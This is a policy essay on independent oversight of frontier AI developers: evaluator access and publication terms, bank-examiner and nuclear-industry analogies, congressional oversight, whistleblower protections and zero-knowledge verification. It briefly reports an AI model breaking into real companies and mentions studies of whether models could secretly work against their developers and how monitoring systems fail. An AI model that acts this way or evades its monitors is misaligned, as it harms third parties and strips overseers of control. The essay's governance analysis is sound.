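On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". As late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

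Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

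Neither reply fully contradicts the sources. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted to approve some reports, and a company that can redact whatever it considers confidential has considerable control over a report even without approving the full text. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring any evaluator from working at two developers at once. The fear is reasonable, since the same few organisations evaluate several competing developers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

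Both precautions could make evaluations worse. Employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one company cannot compare it with others. The dispute is also hard to settle by defining trade secrets more carefully. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

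Evaluators published their own minimum conditions on 18 September, in a letter that more than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October. They asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. They also said that no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with one, and that evaluators' payment should not depend on their findings, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

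The same day, Anthropic announced that it had chosen Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty did not obviously meet those conditions. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, pointed out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Anthropic also pays directly for Accenture's work, though it thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace these payments.

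METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. This makes it less financially dependent on developers than Accenture is. But critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Because the field is small, evaluators who are both qualified and free of such ties may be hard to find.

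Protection from retaliation also has to cover a developer's employees, because evaluators learn much from them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which would make an evaluator's interviews less useful even if OpenAI was right about the dismissals.

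### What the companies agreed to

Later in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It gave up the right to block METR's reports and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agreed with removing it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

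These terms are close to Amodei's promise, but at first only METR had them. Evaluators in a middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, so the company could still allow only their favourable reports to be published. Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no shares in the developer and receive no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition while Anthropic is paying for its work.

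On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six would spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but objected that they would get only the access each assessment needed, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

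The terms had improved since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood had also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several weaknesses, which OpenAI said it had fixed, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The table compares the four arrangements.

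| Arrangement | Access | Control of publication | Can evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face (OpenAI, July to August) | Six days on site, with data on request | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood on agent monitoring (OpenAI, July to August) | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort on site | OpenAI got a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact | No |
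| METR (Anthropic, October) | Close to an employee's | Anthropic can request redactions in narrow categories | Yes, and METR can say whether it agrees |
| Apollo (OpenAI, November) | What the assessment needs | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

METR's two projects at OpenAI overlapped but had different rules on disclosing redactions, which suggests that the terms depended on negotiation rather than principle. Apollo's agreement allows it to report what employees tell it only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could prevent Apollo from publishing a true account that only a frightened employee can give.

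### Government testers without legal powers

A government institute does not need a developer's money and may have secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. But the UK's AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it can test one before release only if the developer agrees.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, said this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of Anthropic's models. Comparable American organisations did get access. The British government responded that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

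Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked the company to exclude AISI, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The White House had reportedly asked for new models to be tested in the US first, which makes the suspicion more plausible, and the June export controls gave Anthropic reason to be cautious. ITPro reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model by 25 September.

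Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that British officials feared the US government alone would review frontier models. Britain's AISI had published its results for Mythos Preview, while its American counterpart, CAISSI, was still publishing nothing. If only the Americans test a model, the public in Britain and elsewhere may learn nothing from the tests.

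Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country. But this would give Britain little leverage over a model that the developer uses only internally or that the US government does not allow the developer to export.

### Resident bank examiners

When Anthropic announced METR's terms, it compared them to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners stationed inside the largest banks. In the United States, most of these examiners work for the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. They can demand the bank's records and question its staff. The bank cannot choose its examiners and must pay fees for its supervision. The agencies rotate examiners to keep them from growing too close to one bank, and a senior examiner generally has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently oversaw.

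Federal rules treat bank examination reports and ratings as the regulator's property. A bank may not publish even its own rating, and an examiner who leaks a report can be prosecuted. One reason is that news of a bad rating could lead customers to withdraw their money, which might cause the bank to fail. But regulators generally have to publish their formal enforcement orders.

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with documents it would normally have kept secret. They showed that supervisors had known about many of the bank's problems. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

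In late 2021 supervisors found serious weaknesses in how the bank prepared for a loss of funding, but rated it satisfactory overall. In May 2022 they criticised its board, its risk management and its internal audit. They downgraded the bank that summer and started drafting an agreement that would commit it to improvements. They had not finished the agreement when the bank failed about seven months later.

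Barr's review blamed the bank's managers but also its supervisors, who had underestimated the danger and had been too slow to make the bank fix known problems. Some staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Embedded evaluators could fail in the same way. The supervisors acted too slowly even though they had more access and power than any AI evaluator has, and their pay did not depend on the bank's goodwill.

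Publishing the findings might have forced the bank to act sooner, or it might have set off the withdrawals sooner. Some of the danger was already public. The bank's accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. Most customers did not react until March 2023, when the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise money.

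### Peer review of nuclear plants

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the country is a member. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other plants spends about two weeks at each plant, watching people work and interviewing them. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

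INPO keeps its ratings and reports from the public so that staff will be frank with its visiting evaluators. But it shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know the plant's rating. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the electricity companies, also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

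Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that companies accepted this pressure because, after Three Mile Island, they thought another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can read INPO's reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them from a campaign group under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. The court reasoned that INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not normally release them to the public. An AI developer that voluntarily gave an evaluator's report to an agency could probably make a similar argument.

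INPO's influence has depended partly on the NRC's power to close a plant. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to make the necessary changes. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer across the industry over the following years, but the NRC was also supervising plants more closely, so we cannot tell how much INPO contributed.

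### Which features carry over to AI

Compulsory access and fees would work well for AI too. A government could charge frontier developers a fee and assign evaluators to them, so evaluators would not have to worry about being invited back. Rotating the evaluators would also help, though few people have the necessary skills, and each new evaluator would need time to learn how a company works.

Secrecy suits bank ratings better than it would suit evaluations of AI developers. An AI developer has no depositors who could bring it down by withdrawing their money overnight, so there is less reason to hide an evaluator's overall judgement. A developer could publish how many serious findings it had not yet fixed and how long each had been open. These figures would show the kind of backlog that built up at Silicon Valley Bank without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Each serious finding could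 also have a deadline, and if the developer missed it, the evaluator would have to report the finding to a regulator with the power to act.

AI companies could easily copy INPO's private meeting of chief executives, and they have a similar reason to care about one another's safety, since a catastrophe caused by one could bring restrictions on all. They would find it harder to copy INPO's use of visiting engineers from other companies. Most electricity companies served different regions when they founded INPO, so they lost little by letting outsiders see how they worked. AI developers compete directly and already worry that neutral evaluators will leak their secrets, so they are unlikely to let in a rival's engineers.

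Nuclear operators have to carry insurance, which gives INPO's ratings force. Frontier developers generally have no comparable duty to insure against a catastrophe, and the worst losses would be more than any insurer could pay. Lawmakers could instead require insurance for smaller harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for an evaluator's rating, and a developer with a poor rating would pay higher premiums before any catastrophe happened.

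## Legislators, inspectors and whistleblowers

Outside evaluators mostly see what a developer agrees to show them. Legislators and inspectors have legal powers of their own, which they can also use against a government agency. To check a secret that someone holds lawfully, they need permission to see it, staff who understand it, a right to the documents and some way of forcing a change. American institutions have these in different proportions:

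| Checker | Permission to see secrets | Technical staff | Right to documents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Members by virtue of office, staff with clearances | Few | Subpoena, usually if the majority agrees | New laws, budgets and publicity |
| Inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) | Cleared staff | Varies by agency | Nearly all the agency's records, and subpoenas for outside documents | Recommendations and reports to Congress |
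| Government Accountability Office | Cleared staff, though intelligence agencies have often resisted | Some | Agency records, with limited power over private companies | Recommendations |
| Federal judge | By virtue of office | Almost none | Records relevant to a case someone has brought | Binding orders |

Congress has been short of technical advice since 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. Inspectors general have better access to an agency's files, but the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors.

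Inspectors also need something to prompt them to act, as the executive branch's secret framework for reviewing AI models shows. De Mooy proposes that if the reviewing body fails to report on its work, it should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If it kept failing to report, the programme would end unless Congress renewed it, which would give officials a reason to report.

### The committee with the nuclear secrets

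Congress once had a committee with all four things, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on it, and no party could hold more than five of either chamber's nine seats. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members did not have to guess what to ask for.

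The committee hired cleared staff and could send bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally cannot do. It later gained control over the commission's budget requests. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who studied it in *Government of the Atom* (1963), thought it was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

It used much of this power to expand the programme. Its leaders pressed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and civilian reactors, sometimes when the commission wanted to go more slowly. Some members served for decades, and their standing in Congress grew with the industry. Few other legislators knew enough of the secret information to challenge them.

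In 1964 and 1965 the US Atomic Energy Commission updated its estimate of the damage a major reactor accident could do. The 1957 estimate put the worst case at 3,400 deaths, and the draft update raised it to as many as 45,000. The commission did not publish the draft, but its chairman told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in general terms that the damage could be substantially greater than estimated in 1957. Congress renewed the law limiting the industry's liability in 1965, and the public did not see the draft until 1973. The committee knew enough to demand a public estimate, but its members wanted the industry to grow.

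Sharing secrets with the committee also created a security risk. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost several pages about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train. The committee's staff had sent them to him.

By the 1970s critics regarded the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a partner of the nuclear programme it was supposed to oversee. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It abolished the joint committee in 1977, and several other committees then shared its work.

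### The intelligence committees

The Senate and House set up their intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigations had exposed illegal spying on Americans. To keep members from growing too close to the agencies, both chambers limited how long a member could serve on the committees. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004 because members were leaving just as they became knowledgeable. Intelligence agencies must keep the committees fully and currently informed, but the president can restrict notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional and committee leaders.

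Even so, these committees have struggled to act on what they know. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but he could not reveal that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. Most of his colleagues on the committee supported the programme. The public learned about it in 2013 from Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

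Wyden could have revealed the programme on the Senate floor, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there. Senator Mike Gravel did something similar in 1971, when he read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. But the Senate can punish a member for revealing secrets, and agencies may share less afterwards.

The Senate committee was more independent when it investigated the CIA's treatment of prisoners. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages over several years and contradicted the agency's claims that brutal interrogations had produced valuable intelligence. CIA employees searched computers that the staff were using, and the agency's director later apologised. In December 2014 the committee published a redacted summary of about 500 pages, but the full report of some 6,700 pages stayed classified.

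The nuclear committee was captured mainly because its members were enthusiastic about the programme. The intelligence committees are more vulnerable to capture through dependence on the agencies, because the agencies control most of the information and members cannot easily take a disagreement to the public. When the committees did confront the CIA, they had the documents and enough staff time to read them. Even then, Sagar's dilemma remained, since the public could not check most of the evidence.

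Congress may soon face the same choice about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals for a joint committee or a select panel on AI, which some incoming House committee chairs oppose because they would lose influence. Their objection still has some merit, because one expert committee would learn faster than several part-time ones but would also be easier to capture. Fixed terms would reduce that risk, as would letting other committees read the same evidence and keeping AI subsidies out of the new committee's control.

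### What the federal bills would give Congress

Under the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous events and capabilities, including models evading oversight, credible attempts to steal model weights, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. Reporting would be required even if no one was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified if the department had designated the models involved as covered.

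The Secretary of Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress about a report of imminent or continuing serious danger. The ten are the four party leaders and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. The list leaves out the senior minority member of each committee, so if one party controlled both chambers, only two of the ten would belong to the other party. The Secretary would not have to give them the report itself.

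The bill sets a 30-day deadline for less urgent matters, but its cross-reference points to supplemental reports. Under a literal reading, Congress might never hear about a less urgent incident if the developer filed only an initial report. This looks like a drafting mistake that legislators could easily correct.

The bill also bars federal, state and local governments from using a developer's report to regulate the developer or punish it for the underlying conduct. They could still use the report to respond to a danger, or act on evidence they obtained independently. This protection would make developers more willing to report. But before officials could penalise a reckless company, they might have to find independent evidence of facts it had already reported.

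Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would have given the government's testing centre a permanent legal basis and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Auditors licensed by the centre would have checked large developers and reported to it, and state attorneys general could have asked for copies of their reports. The GAO would have told Congress whether developers were protecting model weights well enough.

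The draft gave officials and auditors more information than it gave legislators. But it would have made the centre harder to weaken quietly, because abolishing a body set up by law normally takes another law.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. The department could demand code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

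The department would run classified tests and, where feasible, arrange classified assessments by independent experts. Within 360 days, it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including an analysis of the test results, and it would update the plan every year. The bill does not require a public version. Congress would get regular evidence, but from a department that also promotes AI for scientific research. The department would also have to develop options for nationalising AI if superintelligence, meaning AI that could exceed human abilities and escape human control, seemed likely. Because the department might end up running the technology it tests, it could repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest.

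None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that the House sent Moran's reporting bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the Senate bill after it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September but none had reached the floor. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

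The Great American AI Act developed into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do, because stolen weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was injured. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November but not its full text.

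The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown of AI systems offered to outsiders, but it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questioned whether the bill would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

### Questions in Washington and Canberra

In August 2026, Congress began asking why the US testing centre had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News. The centre had not resumed publishing them by November.

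Legislators could require publication by law or make it a condition of the centre's budget. They can also subpoena documents, but the majority party generally controls that power, and the president's party holds the majority in both chambers until January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then take control of both. Oversight may become more energetic, but it is a poor permanent safeguard if committees investigate only presidents of the other party.

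Australia's parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI's Jason Kwon about the company's delay in reporting the Medicare breach in October 2026. Legislators could compare his explanation with the government's own messages.

An Australian committee would struggle to compel an executive living in the United States to appear, so it probably depended on OpenAI's wish to keep the government's goodwill. The committee can hear commercially sensitive or security evidence in private, and publishing that evidence without permission is an offence. Private sessions let witnesses explain technical details, but other experts cannot correct them.

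The inquiry could ask about the Medicare breach only because it already knew the breach had happened. A committee with full legal powers may still miss a deep secret unless an employee tells it what to look for.

### Who may blow the whistle

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act protect some people who report AI risks. The European protections come from the EU's general whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect more people in the United States.

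| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former staff | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a weakness that could let someone steal AI technology |
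| To whom | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress, or a manager |

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover few people. An engineer who sees evidence of a dangerous model while working on something else may not qualify, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the government. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators also removed contractors from the bill to satisfy its opponents. Outside testers are often the first to see a problem, as Irregular's staff could have been when Gemini broke into real companies. SB 53 would not protect the METR researchers working inside Anthropic, because they are not its employees.

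SB 53 protects disclosures only to the recipients it lists, and outside evaluators are not among them. The two OpenAI employees who believed they had lost their jobs for how they communicated with evaluators therefore could not have relied on it for those conversations, whatever the real reason for their dismissal. A developer can invite evaluators to interview its staff even though SB 53 does not protect those staff for answering frankly.

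SB 53 gives covered employees of large developers an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. The company must send the person who makes a disclosure a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. From 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature an anonymised yearly report on the disclosures received.

The European directive protects more people than the American bill but, on its face, fewer kinds of report. It may not protect a worker who reports a frightening capability that breaks no rule. The American bill covers dangers as well as breaches, which suits a field where the law is far behind the technology. It has been in committee since May 2025 without a vote on its text.

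The Great American AI Act draft would also have protected contractors and given employees who suffered retaliation their jobs back and double their lost pay. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act dropped these protections but kept a confidential channel for the public to report incidents. An employee could use that channel, but the act would not stop the developer from dismissing them for using it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a seat in the House in November, has proposed federal protections for AI whistleblowers.

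### When the evidence is a trade secret and classified

In a hypothetical case, an engineer with a security clearance at a frontier developer helps the NSA test an unreleased model. The NSA finds that the model can take over a common type of industrial control system, and classifies the result. The engineer's notes show that this ability came from a new training method, which is a valuable trade secret. In its published framework, the developer promises strict monitoring for a model this capable, but managers let the model work on internal systems without monitoring.

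The trade secret is the easier problem, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who discloses one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the engineer could describe the unclassified training method to California's attorney general. If the framework had contained no relevant commitment, the engineer could still report a danger but might have no suspected breach of law, which the 2016 act requires.

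But the attorney general cannot receive the test result, because state officials do not normally have the necessary clearance and a state law cannot authorise a disclosure that federal secrecy law forbids. The engineer may not be allowed to reveal that the test took place, and showing the result to a lawyer who lacks clearance could be a crime.

Under a 1998 law, employees of intelligence agencies such as the NSA, and of their contractors, may take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may go to the committees directly after notifying the agency and following its instructions for protecting the information.

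This route has two gaps. The law was written for people who work for intelligence agencies, so an engineer whose company joined a voluntary testing programme without a contract may not be covered. An urgent concern also has to involve an intelligence activity. A complaint that the NSA knew about the danger and ignored it might qualify, but a complaint about the company's own monitoring might not.

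The safest course is to give the attorney general less evidence than the inspector general. The engineer could take the full account to the inspector general and ask for a security review of a short statement for the attorney general. It might say only that the company had failed to monitor a model as its framework required. The attorney general could then investigate the broken promise without learning what the NSA had found, while cleared officials assessed the danger.

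The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make it harder for an AI company to punish an engineer who reports a danger, but it would not authorize the engineer to share classified information. The EU's whistleblower directive has a similar gap because it leaves national secrecy laws in place. Congress could close the US gap by designating a cleared office to accept both classified information and company secrets from anyone involved in government testing, including people whose employers take part voluntarily. The office would also need to accept reports of dangers when no law has been broken, and to send serious reports to a congressional committee by a fixed deadline.

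### Whether protection causes leaks

Developers and agencies can object that protecting more whistleblowers will cause more harmful leaks. Employees may misunderstand a result or hold a grudge, and contractors may work for several rivals. A single careless disclosure could irreversibly release a working attack or a model's weights.

A law can protect more whistleblowers without expanding the list of people they may tell. If SB 53 covered contractors, they could still report only to the recipients it lists, which include no journalists or competitors. The law could also require whistleblowers to describe where dangerous files are kept instead of copying the files. The European directive is riskier in this respect because it sometimes protects people who go public. To be protected, they generally have to show that the authorities failed to act, that the danger was imminent, or that reporting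 to the authorities would have led to retaliation or achieved little.

Most people who report wrongdoing seem to prefer official channels. In a 2011 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, only about 2 per cent of employees who reported misconduct went solely to someone outside their company. The survey covered ordinary workplaces and relied on self-reports, so it is weak evidence of how often people would leak classified information.

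Individual cases show how official channels can fail. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA employee, took concerns about waste and illegal surveillance to his superiors, investigators and congressional staff before he contacted a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010 but dropped the serious charges the following year. Snowden said he had no safe official route because he worked for a contractor, though the House Intelligence Committee disputed this. Both men gave weak official channels as a reason for going to the press, though neither case proves that a better channel would have prevented a disclosure.

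In 2019 an intelligence officer used the official channel to report President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to Congress within the required seven days. The inspector general told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and they obtained it after public pressure. The channel kept the complaint secure but let a single official delay it. A whistleblower law for AI could prevent such delays by letting the inspector general send a credible complaint straight to the committees.

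## Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

Evaluators, cleared committees and inspectors general read the secret evidence and ask everyone else to trust their account of it. Some methods rely less on an intermediary by letting a company or state prove one specific statement, such as "this is the model the regulator tested", while the checker learns little else. The checker still has to trust something, but it may be a measuring device, a computer chip or a piece of mathematics.

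### Managed access to suspect sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The site might be an ordinary factory with trade secrets, or a military base that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore provides for "managed access", in which the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors will see.

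The host may remove papers, log off computers and cover equipment. It may limit sample analysis to checking for banned or controlled chemicals, so that inspectors learn nothing about its other products. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. If one of 20 buildings hid a weapons workshop, inspectors who picked five at random would have a one in four chance of finding it, and the host could not know which five to clean out.

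A host that covers an object must still make every reasonable effort to show that the object is unrelated to the suspected breach, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

The state AI laws let developers redact trade secrets but do not impose this second duty. For example, a developer that refused to describe its monitoring system could let an evaluator attack the system and publish how many attacks the system caught.

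Managed access gives the host time to remove evidence, and this weakness would be worse for AI. The host can delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, so the inspectors watch the site's exits for vehicles carrying evidence away. Watching the exits would not reveal whether the host had deleted computer files. The method also lacks a real test, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

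### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

A treaty that required states to dismantle nuclear warheads would need a way to detect decoys, because a state might hand over a fake and keep the real weapon. But inspectors cannot examine a warhead closely without learning how to build one. Engineers have proposed sealed machines that measure the warhead and show only a green or red light. The inspected state might fear that the machine secretly records the design, and the inspectors might fear that the state has rigged it to show green.

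Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed a way to avoid measuring the design at all. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. They explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove that both hold the same number without revealing the number:

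1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair, and picks a new number for each pair.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If Alice had rigged one pair, he would miss it only one time in ten.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly held the same number.

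Bob might count 8,412 marbles in each bucket, but he does not know how many were there before Alice added hers, so he learns almost nothing about the bags.

Their paper in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), applied this reasoning to warheads. It replaces the marbles with bubbles that form in a detector when neutrons hit it:

1. Both sides accept one warhead as genuine.
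2. The host privately preloads sets of detectors with a "negative" of that warhead, putting more bubbles where the warhead blocks more neutrons.
3. The inspector randomly decides which set goes behind the genuine warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
4. A machine fires neutrons through both objects, which adds bubbles to the detectors.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows the same total, as if nothing had stood in front of it.

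An inch of steel blocks about 44 per cent of the neutrons and an inch of aluminium about 27 per cent. Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would show 1,000 bubbles. The host preloads 440 bubbles in the detector behind the steel and 270 in the one behind the aluminium. The neutrons add 560 and 730, so both detectors show about 1,000 and the inspector cannot tell which metal was where. If a fake had aluminium in place of the steel, the detector behind it would show about 1,170.

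A cheating host could prepare a second negative to match the fake. But the inspector assigns the detectors at random, so the fake gets the wrong detector half the time. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method on steel and aluminium cubes hidden under a cover. When the cubes matched the reference, the counts varied randomly around the expected total. Three fake arrangements stood out clearly. In a fourth, one aluminium cube replaced a steel one. The resulting difference would arise by chance about once in 77 tests, so an inspector might want to repeat the measurement. The experiment used no nuclear material.

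Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, describe a more basic limit in their review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. The procedure proves only that the objects are alike, and they could all be empty containers. Someone has to establish by other means that the reference warhead is real and then guard it between inspections. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests that inspectors make an unannounced visit to a missile base, pick a weapon at random and keep it under joint custody.

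The Sandia reviewers also note that a failed test reveals part of the negative. This discourages cheating, but an honest host who misaligns a warhead by a few millimetres could also reveal part of its design.

### Fingerprints for a redacted report

People who read a redacted safety report want to know that the regulator read the same report and that the developer has not changed it since. A cryptographic commitment can show them this. The developer publishes a value, usually a fingerprint produced by a hash function, that ties the developer to the report's text without revealing it.

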